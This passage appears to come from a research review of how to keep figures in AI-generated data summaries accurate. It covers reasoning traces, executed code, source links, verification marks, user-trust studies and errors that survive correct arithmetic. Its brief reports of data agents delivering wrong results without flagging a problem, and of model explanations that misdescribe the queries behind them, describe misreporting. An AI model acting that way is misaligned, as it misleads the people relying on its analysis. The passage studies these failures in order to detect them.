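A trace can't correct a figure if the model doesn't use the trace to produce it. To test whether the model does, researchers usually change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a careful version in which a program recalculates what the answer should be after the change. In the clinic trace, for example, changing the increase from 100 visits to 120 should change the growth rate to 15%. The protocol also includes edits that preserve the meaning and should not affect the answer.

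In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) instead of editing their text. They gave two small models invented facts and asked them to follow a chain of two to six lookups, stating each intermediate result. They then replaced the activations at one stated result with those from a run where that result was different. If the final answer depended on that step, it should change to one particular wrong answer.

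Replacing a stated step changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers made the replacement at a random position. Replacing the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in 83% of cases, so the stated steps had nearly as much influence as the facts. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on its steps in only 54.8% of cases, and its rate fell from 68% for chains of two lookups to 30% for chains of six.

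Editing the text of the same steps changed Qwen3-4B's answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, because the model may reread the altered text. Rereading makes it harder to tell how the model reached its answer, but a system that inserts correct results into a trace depends on it. Text edits may change summaries less often, because copying an invented name is simpler than writing a report.

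How much a model's answer depends on its written steps may also vary with the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that traces tend to reflect a model's reasoning when the model needs them to succeed, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A current model probably doesn't need a trace to calculate that visits rose 12.5%, so the steps it writes may have little to do with how it got the answer. It is more likely to need one to add up figures from 3,000 clinics.

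Even a clear mistake in a trace often has no effect on the answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), about 89% to 90% of the faulty steps in models' traces weren't used to derive the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models answering questions about a passage make more unsupported statements in their traces than in their answers. An editor who finds an error in a trace therefore still has to check the summary, and a trace without errors doesn't prove the summary is right.

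None of these experiments used EpiNarrate. Changing a percentage in its VALUES field and regenerating the bullet would show whether the bullet depends on the block.

### What the steps contain and how long they are

A trace might help because of its content, or because writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate these two explanations on mathematics problems. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired traces in which a model followed the same plan but used at least 1.5 times as many tokens in one as in the other.

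This control matters because models tend to write longer traces when they are struggling. Without it, long traces looked harmful. With it, the extra length lowered the accuracy of 13 independently trained reasoning models by only 0.5 percentage points and raised the accuracy of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) by 1.9 points. In a blind analysis of the extra text, checking a result distinguished successful long traces from unsuccessful ones in both groups of models. Substituting a result back into the problem also did so for the distilled models. Restating or elaborating did not do so in either group.

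In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points compared with the short solutions, while real explanations of similar length raised it by 2 to 25 points. But on commonsense questions, longer explanations made two of the four model families less accurate, so the benefit may not extend to every kind of text.

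This suggests that a data summary would benefit more from a short trace with a real check than from a long trace. For example, "12.5% of 800 is 100, and 800 + 100 = 900" checks the growth rate. EpiNarrate's CHECK field could include this kind of calculation, but the published version doesn't test any numbers.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template for the missing experiment. In it, six language models solved 40 kinds of task in three ways. The tasks included arithmetic, sorting and graph problems.

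| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| The model writes code and works out its result in text | 17.4% |
| A computer runs the same code | 48.8% |

Writing the steps as code made no difference to accuracy unless a computer ran the code. In 33% of cases, running the code gave the right answer when the model's own working did not, and the reverse happened in fewer than 2%. The tasks were hard and the models were mostly small or old, so running code would help less with a simple percentage change. The experiment also had no version without written steps, so it can't show whether writing out steps improves accuracy.

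Running code isn't always more accurate than reasoning in text when the model must write the program for a messy table. In *SciTaRC* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 69.3% of questions about scientific tables correctly with written reasoning but only 36.1% with code. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) compares a system that runs Python with a model that reasons in text. Both answered the same 2,783 questions correctly, the Python system alone answered another 315 correctly, and the text model alone answered another 768 correctly. But the text model failed at calculations such as averages, even when it had all the numbers.

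*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (2026) studies reports instead of short answers. It found a numerical hallucination rate of 24.6% for a system that checks figures with SQL, compared with 38.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But the SQL-checking system also searches through many possible reports, which could account for some of the difference.

A fair test for summaries could extend the comparison of one model with and without calculated results to include written steps, with the same facts and formulas in every version. For total growth in the clinic table, the versions could be:

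| Version | What comes before the sentence |
|---|---|
| No trace | The cells 800 and 900, and an instruction to report growth relative to 2024 |
| Filler | The same, plus text as long as the trace but without any calculation |
| Trace | The same, plus steps and results that the model writes itself |
| Executed calculation | The same steps, with results that a program fills in |

Comparing the trace and filler versions would show what the content of the steps contributes, and comparing the last two would show what reliable arithmetic adds. The executed version could print the operations the program performed, as Bruno (2026) does for mathematics problems in *Moxia*.

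Every version should have to report the same list of facts, because a block like EpiNarrate's can also change how many claims a model makes. The researchers should remove all calculation traces before anyone marks the summaries, because a trace could make a figure easier to confirm. They would then count wrong figures and omitted facts separately.

Such a test would need far more data than the EpiNarrate evaluation, whose three reports contain 90 numerical claims. If a model gets 5% of its figures wrong without writing out its calculation steps, detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 900 figures per version (at 80% power and the 5% significance level). It would take even more if errors tend to occur in the same summaries.

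## Do links from figures to their sources help readers catch errors?

A reader who doubts a figure in a summary has to find the cells behind it, which takes time in a large table. A source link, which is a machine-readable connection from a figure to the data cell or calculation behind it, lets the reader point at the figure and see where it came from. The link helps only if readers use it and notice the errors it reveals, since it doesn't correct them.

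### Placeholders that name the data

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, built an early system of this kind, called SymGen. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt contains the data in JSON, with a name for every field.
2. The model writes a text with placeholders, such as `{{ visitor.city }}`, where the values belong.
3. A parser replaces each placeholder with the value of that field.
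4. When the reader hovers over a value, a tooltip names the field and the table highlights the cell.

A placeholder can also contain a formula. For the clinic table, the model could write:

`North had {{ north.visits_2025 }} visits in 2025, up {{ 100 * (north.visits_2025 - north.visits_2024) / north.visits_2024 }}%.`

The parser turns this into "North had 460 visits in 2025, up 15.0%." FACTS, the query-and-template system, uses similar placeholders but reuses one template for many tables. SymGen's model writes new text each time.

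In the direct variant of SymGen, the model includes placeholders from the start. In the indirect variant, it first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with placeholders, which takes about twice as many tokens. GPT-3.5 couldn't do this reliably, so the researchers used the indirect variant only with GPT-4. The table gives GPT-4's BLEU scores when the prompt included one or two sample texts.

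| Task | Ordinary text | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of fictional people | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball reports | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Placeholders therefore reduce overlap with the reference texts only slightly. In another test, which came closer to measuring accuracy, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists, some with deliberately altered facts, and then answered questions from the finished texts. Without sample texts in the prompt, 71.8% of the answers matched the data for SymGen and 69.1% for ordinary text. With two samples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%. Placeholders also introduce a new kind of failure, because the parser can't fill one that refers to a missing field. In the worst setting, 4% of the texts contained at least one "undefined".

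Formulas helped more when the arithmetic was hard. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 solved 95% with either written steps or SymGen. On a version of the problems with much larger numbers, it solved 64% with written steps and 75% with SymGen.

### The right value from the wrong field

The parser guarantees that the text displays the value of the named field or the result of the formula. It doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right one. All three of these clinic sentences would have working links:

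| What the model writes | What the reader sees (rounded) | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `East had {{ north.visits_2025 }} visits` | East had 460 visits | North's cell |
| `North rose {{ north.visits_2025 - north.visits_2024 }}%` | North rose 60% | A difference instead of a rate |
| `Visits rose {{ 100 * (total.visits_2025 - total.visits_2024) / total.visits_2025 }}%` | Visits rose 11% | Division by the later total |

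In the first sentence, the highlighted cell is in North's row, so an attentive reader will see the mistake. Highlighting doesn't help with the other two, because the correct and incorrect formulas use the same cells. To find those mistakes, the reader has to see the formula.

SymGen rarely chose the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in basketball reports about 20 games and judged 99.8% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. They also added links afterwards by searching the text for each value in the data. Only 35% of those links were correct with GPT-3.5 and 46% with GPT-4, presumably because the same small numbers occur many times in a basketball table.

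Linking figures to sources by matching their values is also risky with current systems. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. People labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. A program that added links this way would link many wrong figures to plausible sources.

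### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A link leaves the comparison to the reader. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that software should do part of it. Under this protocol, a database supplies each value as a record with an ID, an indicator, a place, a date and a unit. Solatorio calls the record a claim, and the model has to put every number it takes from one into a tag with the record's ID:

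`North had <claim id="n25">460</claim> visits in 2025.`

The renderer, which is the software that displays the text, looks up the record and compares the two numbers. If *v* is the displayed number and *r* the recorded one, an application can allow any of four rules:

- **Exact:** *v* = *r*.
- **Rounding:** *v* and *r* are equal after both are rounded to *d* decimal places.
- **Alias:** *v* × *s* = *r* for an approved scale *s*, such as 1,000 for "K".
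- **Tolerance:** |*v* − *r*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*r*|), and the text includes a word such as "about". The application sets the absolute limit δ and the relative limit ρ.

A tagged number gets a "verified" mark if it passes the check and a warning if it fails. Untagged numbers get no mark.

Solatorio proves that every verified number satisfies an allowed rule for some record, that a correctly tagged number passes, and that all other numbers stay unverified. Stricter rules never add verification marks. The model can't change a number's status by typing a check mark, but a reader might mistake a typed check mark for a verification mark unless the renderer removes it.

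These results follow almost directly from how the renderer works. They assume that the code applies the rules correctly, and they don't show whether the records are true or whether a sentence cites the right record. If the model wrote `East had <claim id="n25">460</claim> visits`, the renderer would still mark the 460, because it matches n25, which is North's record.

The rules for comparing a figure with its source can also be too loose or too strict. The rounding rule rounds both numbers, so if the data give the Philippines' economic growth as 5.7% and the rule allows whole numbers, it accepts "6.4%" as well as "6%". In a published example of the exact rule, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the renderer added a warning. No rule checks words, so none would catch that the same sentence called the growth "projected" when nothing in the record did.

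PCN currently covers only values already in the database. In the clinic sentence, 460 could get a mark, but 15% could not unless the database stored North's growth rate as a record. Solatorio leaves derived figures to future work. The paper reports no experiments with readers. It mentions early tests of whether models add the tags but gives no results.

A missing mark also doesn't show that a figure is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker identifies a number's source from the words around it. It certified 85 of the labeled claims, and people could trace 78 of those to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. People could still trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another, so a reader who distrusted every unmarked number would reject many good ones.

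### Transparent documents

Piscitelli, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, extend source links beyond numbers to words such as "better" and "largest". They use Fluid, a programming language that records which data each result depends on as a program runs.

An author starts with a finished text and its data and selects a phrase. A language model writes a Fluid expression that should produce the phrase, and the system runs it. If the result is an error or a different phrase, the model tries again. If the result matches, the author hovers over the phrase to see which data it depends on, then accepts or rejects the expression. Readers of the finished document can also hover over the phrase to see that data.

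The phrase also changes with the data. In the researchers' example, "does not further improve" becomes "further improves" when the experimental results change. In the clinic summary, an expression could calculate which region grew fastest and print its name. Hovering over "East" would then highlight all six regional figures, because the comparison uses all of them.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on descriptions from Moosavi and colleagues' collection of scientific tables. The model wrote a correct expression 74.9% of the time when the prompt stated the phrase to produce, and 57.1% when it didn't. It succeeded with 97% of maximums and minimums, but only 20% of differences and none of the rankings.

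An expression can produce the right phrase from the wrong data. In one example, the text describes a model called BiLSTM as having "better" accuracy than another, but the expression compares their training times. BiLSTM's training time is also the higher number, so the result is still "better". Hovering highlights the times instead of the accuracies, so the author can spot the mistake.

Changing the data can also expose such coincidences. For "East added 50 visits", the correct formula is 200 − 150, but South's 250 visits in 2024 minus East's 200 in 2025 also gives 50. If a tester changes South's figure to 260, the wrong formula returns 60 even though East's figures haven't changed. Piscitelli and colleagues ran 300 tests of this kind, and 121 revealed at least one error, though the system eventually succeeded in 42 of those. The authoring tool doesn't yet include these tests, and the researchers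 haven't studied whether readers of transparent documents catch more errors.

### Links to sentences instead of cells

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text sources. For each sentence of an answer or summary, GPT-4o writes a small program using four operations: paraphrase, compress, fuse and extract. The program specifies which source sentences it uses, and these automatically become the citations.

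The researchers compared this with ALCE, a method in which the model writes its citations along with the text. They used language models to assess whether the cited documents support each statement and whether each citation is relevant. The scores combine both assessments.

| Task | ALCE | GenerationPrograms | Sentences without a citation, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (ASQA) | 62.7 | 87.1 | 25.8% |
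| Long answers (LFQA) | 55.4 | 94.4 | 40.0% |
| Summaries of several documents | 63.8 | 94.4 | 25.4% |

Every sentence from GenerationPrograms had a citation. Its answers scored slightly worse on automatic measures, with exact matches on ASQA falling from 44% to 41%.

A language model carries out each operation, so the program records which sentences the model received but can't guarantee that the new sentence follows from them. The reader still has to compare the new sentence with its sources.

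### How readers use links

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test SymGen. Each person read four basketball summaries, two with links and two without, and decided whether each matched the table. About half of the summaries contained a wrong number, which the researchers had introduced by replacing one placeholder with another whose value was at most two units away. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

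| Average | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Time per summary | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

In one study, participants found errors equally often with and without links, even though every error came from a wrong field that the tooltip would have named. With links, they took about a fifth less time and felt slightly more confident, but they were no more accurate. The study didn't test errors caused by wrong formulas or wrong words.

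A later study found a much larger benefit. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) linked phrases in GPT-4's summaries of medical notes to passages in the notes. Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real hallucinations. They got 70% of answers right with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). With links, they were also faster, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9, but no more confident. When experts had already verified the summaries, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

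The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Kambhamettu and colleagues' questions pointed readers to the part of the summary that was wrong, while SymGen's readers had to search the whole text for one altered number. Medical notes are also harder to search than a labeled table, and without links, many participants may have answered from the summary without checking the notes.

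Those links were less reliable than SymGen's, because a model added them after writing the summary. Experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate a summary's accuracy.

The amount of evidence a link shows also matters. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) includes a study of eight people who checked a model's answers against documents. Without source passages, they often resorted to keyword search, but they found long passages hard to interpret. A link from a clinic total to 3,000 highlighted rows would be hard to interpret too.

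Readers may also notice a problem without correcting it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers. One interface showed which statements the papers supported and what the text had left out, and the other gave ordinary citations. Participants trusted the AI less with the detailed interface, but they didn't edit its text more than they did with ordinary citations. They had limited time, and some found the detailed interface cluttered.

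### Whether a verification mark makes readers check less

None of these studies tested a mark like PCN's. The closest evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which compared showing people evidence with showing them a verdict. It asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model, which participants were told was a different AI checking the answer.

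| Support | Time per answer | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw the explanation missed far more errors, especially in longer answers that combined several facts. But they also accepted nearly all the correct answers, so the differences in correct judgments were not statistically significant.

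This doesn't show that a PCN mark would have the same effect. The explanations often defended wrong answers because the prompt asked the model to justify them, whereas PCN's renderer would flag a number that didn't match its record. But readers might assume a PCN mark also covers claims the renderer never checked. In "Visits reached 900 after a new clinic opened", a mark beside the 900 could make the whole sentence look verified.

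Experiments suggest that people often trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but their distrust may have been the reason they checked.

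*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, found that links increased trust in AI search results by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them. However, colored highlights showing the AI's confidence reduced trust, even when that confidence was high. A verification mark could therefore raise trust, as links did, or remind readers that some of the text might be wrong.

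Labels that name a human checker carry a similar risk. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which AI-generated study materials had an "expert-verified" label. Students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking systematically, largely because they knew the tutor who had checked the materials. The paper warns that such a label could stay in place after the checking becomes careless, and recommends recording what was checked, when and by whom. It doesn't measure whether students missed more errors.

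The wording of a mark might reduce the risk. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review of this research, notes that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much people relied on its diagnostic advice, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people catch errors. By that logic, "matches North, 2025" would be a better label for the 460 than "verified", because a reader could see that the number didn't belong in a sentence about East. The studies described here haven't tested such a label.

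## Which errors survive a correct computation?

A program can carry out the wrong instructions correctly. For example, it might calculate the percentage increase in clinic visits by dividing the rise by the 2025 total instead of the earlier total, and return 11.1%.

Such errors are common in automated analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 failed runs by DS-STAR, an AI agent that analyzes data files and repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. People make similar errors when they write about data. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 300 claims about data that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true, and found that only 35% contained a wrong or mislabeled number.

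The table gives an example of each kind of error that can remain when the arithmetic is correct, and the check that seems best suited to it.

| Surviving error | Clinic example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or filter | "Visits rose 11%" | A second query, written independently |
| Invalid comparison | "North's 60% beat East's 33%" | A list of permitted comparisons |
| Wrong word around a right number | "South collapsed, down 4%" | Thresholds from a domain expert |
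| Unsupported cause | "East added 50 visits after a new clinic opened" | A written source that gives the cause, or a domain expert |
| Misleading selection | "Visits fell 4% in the South" as the only headline | An editor; no automatic check has been tested |
| Unstated assumption | "Clinic services improved, with visits up 12.5%" | A domain expert |
| Mistake in the source data | North's 480 visits entered as 460 | Consistency rules, or the original records |

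### Valid code for the wrong question

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how a query can run without errors and still fail to answer the question. It may group rows by the wrong column, report total revenue when a decision depends on revenue per customer, or select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. The model's explanation can hide the mistake, for example by describing the query as excluding trial accounts when it includes them. An editor has to read the query itself to notice. *DataSage* (2025) lists correct code that is irrelevant to the question as a recurring failure of agents that search data for insights.

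Rows that don't belong in a calculation are a particular problem. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tables changed in 12 ways that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the columns. It counted how often a model got a question wrong after answering it correctly before the change. For all eight models, the most harmful change was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations. The Total row in the clinic table could make a query's result wrong in the same way.

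A second query could expose a wrong formula if its writer saw the question but not the first query. One query would return 11.1% and the other 12.5%, and a person could decide which was right. Suppose each writer picks the wrong formula 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases and exactly one will be wrong in 18%. If they always misread the question in the same way, the second query won't reveal any of their errors. T2R-bench uses a similar idea to score reports, with three coding models voting, but it doesn't measure how many wrong formulas the vote catches.

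Checks during the analysis can also help. *Fail Loudly* presents RADAR, a system that separates interpreting a task from validating each step, so that an agent can stop and revise its work. Across three benchmarks, RADAR reduced both silent errors and runs that delivered no result.

### Invalid comparisons and wrong words

A comparison can be false even when both of its figures are correct. North accounted for 60% of the net rise in visits, and East's visits grew by 33.3%. The sentence "North's 60% beat East's 33%" is a false comparison because the 60% is a share of the net rise of 100 visits, while the 33% is a share of East's 150 visits in 2024. North's visits grew by 15%, compared with 33.3% for East, and North's increase equalled 60% of the net rise, compared with 50% for East.

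Fu and colleagues call this a denominator mismatch, one of the faults they identified in 700 charts and texts from fact-checking sites, research datasets and controversial websites. Another is comparing totals without adjusting for size, as in the claim that the United States did more COVID-19 tests in eight days than South Korea did in eight weeks. Concluding from North's 460 visits that people there use clinics more than people in East would be the same mistake, because the table doesn't give the regions' populations.

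A list of permitted comparisons, such as the one Datta and colleagues use for epidemic projections, could require both figures to have the same measure and base. Someone who knows the subject has to write or at least check the list. Datta and colleagues didn't count how many invalid comparisons their rules prevented.

The words around a number can be wrong too. Fu and colleagues' examples include calling a steady increase a "surge" and leaving unclear whether a change is in percent or percentage points. Software can check a word like "collapsed" only after an expert sets a threshold for it, as with "expanded aggressively" in the energy reports. Onderková (2026), in *Intentional Inference for Insight Generation*, points out that "fresh breeze" means a specific range of wind speeds to a meteorologist but not to most readers. Even a technically correct phrase may need an explanation.

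### Figures joined to the wrong explanation

Even if the clinic table listed the date a new clinic opened in East, the order of events wouldn't prove the clinic caused the rise in visits. Fu and colleagues found faulty causal reasoning in 23.8% of the examples they took from research datasets of charts. One example was the argument that carbon dioxide emissions must have raised crop yields because the two rose together. That argument leaves out irrigation, fertilizer and improvements in plant genetics.

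Company reports often explain their figures, but the explanation may be many pages away from the table. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model connects a real figure to a real explanation of something else. In a 2015 bank report, for example, loan growth raised interest income, while lower interest rates pushed it down. One system's summary instead linked loan growth to a decline in the bank's yield.

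Suppose the clinic table came with a note that a new clinic in North had attracted more patients. The sentence "East added 50 visits after a new clinic opened" would then combine a correct figure with a documented event, but the note wouldn't support linking them because the new clinic is in North.

LOOMSUM tries to preserve the right connections in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text and tables into short claims. Each claim keeps a reference to its source, and table claims also keep their headers, units and dates.
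2. The model links each figure to claims in the text that explain, compare or qualify it. Its instructions forbid adding new facts.
3. It merges claims that say the same thing and keeps conflicting ones apart.
4. It plans the order of the claims and notes which links the summary must preserve.
5. It writes the summary from this plan, with a few sample summaries as a guide, and lists the claims behind each sentence.

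The model needs no extra training, but it performs every step itself, including the linking. The recorded links let a person check its choices but don't guarantee that those choices are right. No program verifies the arithmetic.

### Scoring a claim by its weakest part

Zhou and colleagues also propose a metric called Table-Grounded Faithfulness, or TGF. It splits a summary into claims and retrieves evidence for each from the source. A model judge, o3-mini, then gives up to three ratings from 1 to 5:

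- Numeric grounding (N) measures whether the source supports the figure, including its unit, date and subject.
- Analysis support (A) measures whether the source supports the trend, comparison or explanation.
- Relation consistency (R) measures whether the source connects the figure to that explanation.

The judge rates each claim three times. The metric converts every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 with (rating − 1) / 4 and averages the results. A claim's score F is then

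F = N for a figure alone

F = A for an interpretation alone

F = min(N, A, R) for a figure joined to an interpretation

A summary's TGF is the average of F over its claims. For the sentence about East and the new clinic, the judge might give N = 1, A = 1 and R = 0. The minimum of the three, 0, is a more fitting score than their average, 0.67, because the sentence's main point is false.

TabFaith, a 2026 benchmark by Bukkapatnam and Mehta, focuses on the table. According to Zhou and colleagues, its metric, STAF, checks claims against table cells and covers numerical, relational, comparative and temporal errors. Such a metric is better suited to claims like "North grew fastest" than to the sentence about the new clinic, because the evidence against that sentence is in the note.

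### What linking contributed

Zhou and colleagues tested LOOMSUM on two sets of American financial reports from the FINDSum dataset, one covering company results and the other covering liquidity, meaning cash, debt and capital. They also used USTT, a dataset of much shorter Chinese financial texts with tables. The table compares LOOMSUM with three other systems. Coverage here measures how much of the human-written summary a system reproduces in claims that the source supports.

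| System | Results: TGF / coverage | Liquidity: TGF / coverage | USTT: TGF / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOMSUM | 71.4 / 17.8 | 79.4 / 18.0 | 63.7 / 19.8 |
| Retrieval of relevant passages and rows | 69.5 / 13.1 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 60.6 / 15.3 |
| Whole document in one prompt | 68.2 / 14.7 | 69.3 / 17.8 | 58.5 / 18.4 |
| TextRank, which copies sentences | 63.2 / 12.3 | 65.9 / 12.1 | 66.4 / 19.1 |

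LOOMSUM had the highest coverage on all three datasets and the highest TGF on both sets of American reports. Its summaries of company results were more than twice as long as those of the other systems that used both text and tables, which may explain part of its lead in coverage there.

TextRank had the highest TGF on USTT. The researchers attribute this to its cautious approach of copying a few sentences, which avoids many mistakes. In one example, its summary included facts about monetary policy but left out all four exchange-rate facts that the human summary emphasized. Across USTT, though, its coverage was less than one point below LOOMSUM's. The gap was larger on a score for choosing the same numbers as the human summary, where TextRank scored 21.4 and LOOMSUM scored 27.4.

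TextRank copies its sentences from the source, so its TGF should be close to 100, yet it scored between 63 and 66. Copied sentences can mislead when they lose their context, but the judge or the search for evidence probably caused many true claims to be rejected as well.

An ablation shows what each part of LOOMSUM added to TGF on the American reports.

| Version | Results | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|
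| Separate claims from text and tables | about 55.6 | about 58.9 |
| With links | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| With links and a plan | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| With links, a plan and sample summaries | 71.4 | 79.4 |

Links raised the score by about seven points, but from a low starting point. A single prompt with the whole document scored 68.2 and 69.3, far better than the version with separate claims. Splitting a report into claims therefore seems to lose connections that the links partly restore. Without sample summaries, LOOMSUM scored lower than the retrieval system on both sets. When both systems had the same samples, LOOMSUM led by only 1.0 point on company results and 2.0 on liquidity. Each system ran only once, so it's unclear whether such a small lead would persist in repeated runs.

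Three people also rated claims from 150 summaries of American reports, without knowing which system had written them. The correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.63 for relation consistency, 0.52 for numeric grounding and 0.31 for analysis support. For relation consistency, TGF agreed with people much better than AlignScore and SummaC, two general faithfulness metrics. The low figure for analysis support suggests that the judge is less reliable at judging whether an explanation has enough evidence. The correlations cover each rating separately, so they don't validate the rule of taking the minimum.

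TGF is also expensive. Scoring one summary of company results cost $0.35, compared with $0.015 to write it. LOOMSUM and its metric need a source that explains the figures. When the source is just a table, only someone who knows the clinics could say why visits to East rose.

### True statements that mislead

"Visits fell 4% in the South" is correct, and the right query supports it. As the only headline, it would suggest that clinics were losing patients in a year when total visits rose 12.5%. A writer could also dismiss the South's loss of 10 visits by accurately describing it as barely 1% of all visits. Fu and colleagues call this scope dilution, and one of their examples presents COVID-19 deaths as a small fraction of the population.

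They found selective reasoning in 24.4% of the examples from controversial websites, compared with 15.0% of the fact-checked claims. On those websites, misleading arguments relied more on real numbers taken out of context than on false ones. Interactive charts make this easy. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) describes how people can use public dashboards to make a data point look unusually good or bad by choosing the time frame, the axes and what to compare it with.

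Queries may make the problem worse. Onderková describes SQuirreL, a system in which a language model proposes an insight about a table and writes an SQL query for it. A program runs the query, and the model writes a sentence from the result. Compared with direct prompting, this produced fewer incorrect insights but more misleading ones, so the overall quality was about the same. Onderková mainly blames messy tables and the difficulty of writing good SQL. In a preliminary evaluation, however, people found SQuirreL's insights less trivial and more interesting.

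Onderková calls a claim misleading if it suggests that something is unique when it isn't. "Alice has two cookies" is misleading if Bob also has two. "North grew in 2025" could mislead in the same way, because East grew as well. A program could check for this by running the same test on every region and reporting how many pass.

The South headline is harder to catch. A checker with a list of required facts would flag a summary that omitted total growth, but it would pass one that gave the total only in the last paragraph. A stricter rule could require any headline about one region to include the total. None of these studies tested such a rule, so for now an editor has to judge these headlines.

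### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A calculation can also depend on a fact that the table doesn't state. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek looked for such unstated facts in the human-written reference texts of LogicNLG, a dataset of statements about Wikipedia tables. They stored each table as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, and had Qwen 3.5 35B turn each statement into a query. If the query failed, the model suggested an assumption that would make the statement true, and Prolog tested it.

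One statement says that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars. The table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M, so the statement is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as one car. A checker that counts three cars will reject the statement, though the writer may have counted the Alfa Romeos as one.

The system verified about 80% of the reference texts. Onderková and Dušek examined 20 of the rest by hand. Ten had failed because the query was badly written, six because the text named something incorrectly, and four because the text depended on an unstated assumption. One such assumption was that the last row of a table was a total, as in the clinic table. If the sample is representative, about 4% of all reference texts depend on an unstated assumption and about 6% contain a wrong name or value, but 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

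These gaps affect evaluation as well as writing. A metric that compares a summary with a reference text may penalize a model for making a different but equally reasonable assumption. Onderková proposes a score for this, called logical grounding:

LG = e^(−f(A, M))

M is the number of misleading claims, and A is a weighted count of missing assumptions, with more weight on those that have several plausible interpretations. The score would fall from 1 toward 0 as M and A increased, but Onderková hasn't yet settled on the function f. The assumptions are also difficult to detect. Direct detection with a language model flagged 29% of the statements, which Onderková considers far too many.

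Some insights need knowledge that isn't in the table. A low rating may be good on one scale and bad on another, and a rule change can make two years impossible to compare. "Clinic services improved, with visits up 12.5%" assumes that more visits are a good sign, but visits could also have risen because more people were ill. A domain expert could catch this problem, but querying the table again wouldn't reveal it because the result would still be 12.5%.

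### Mistakes in the source data

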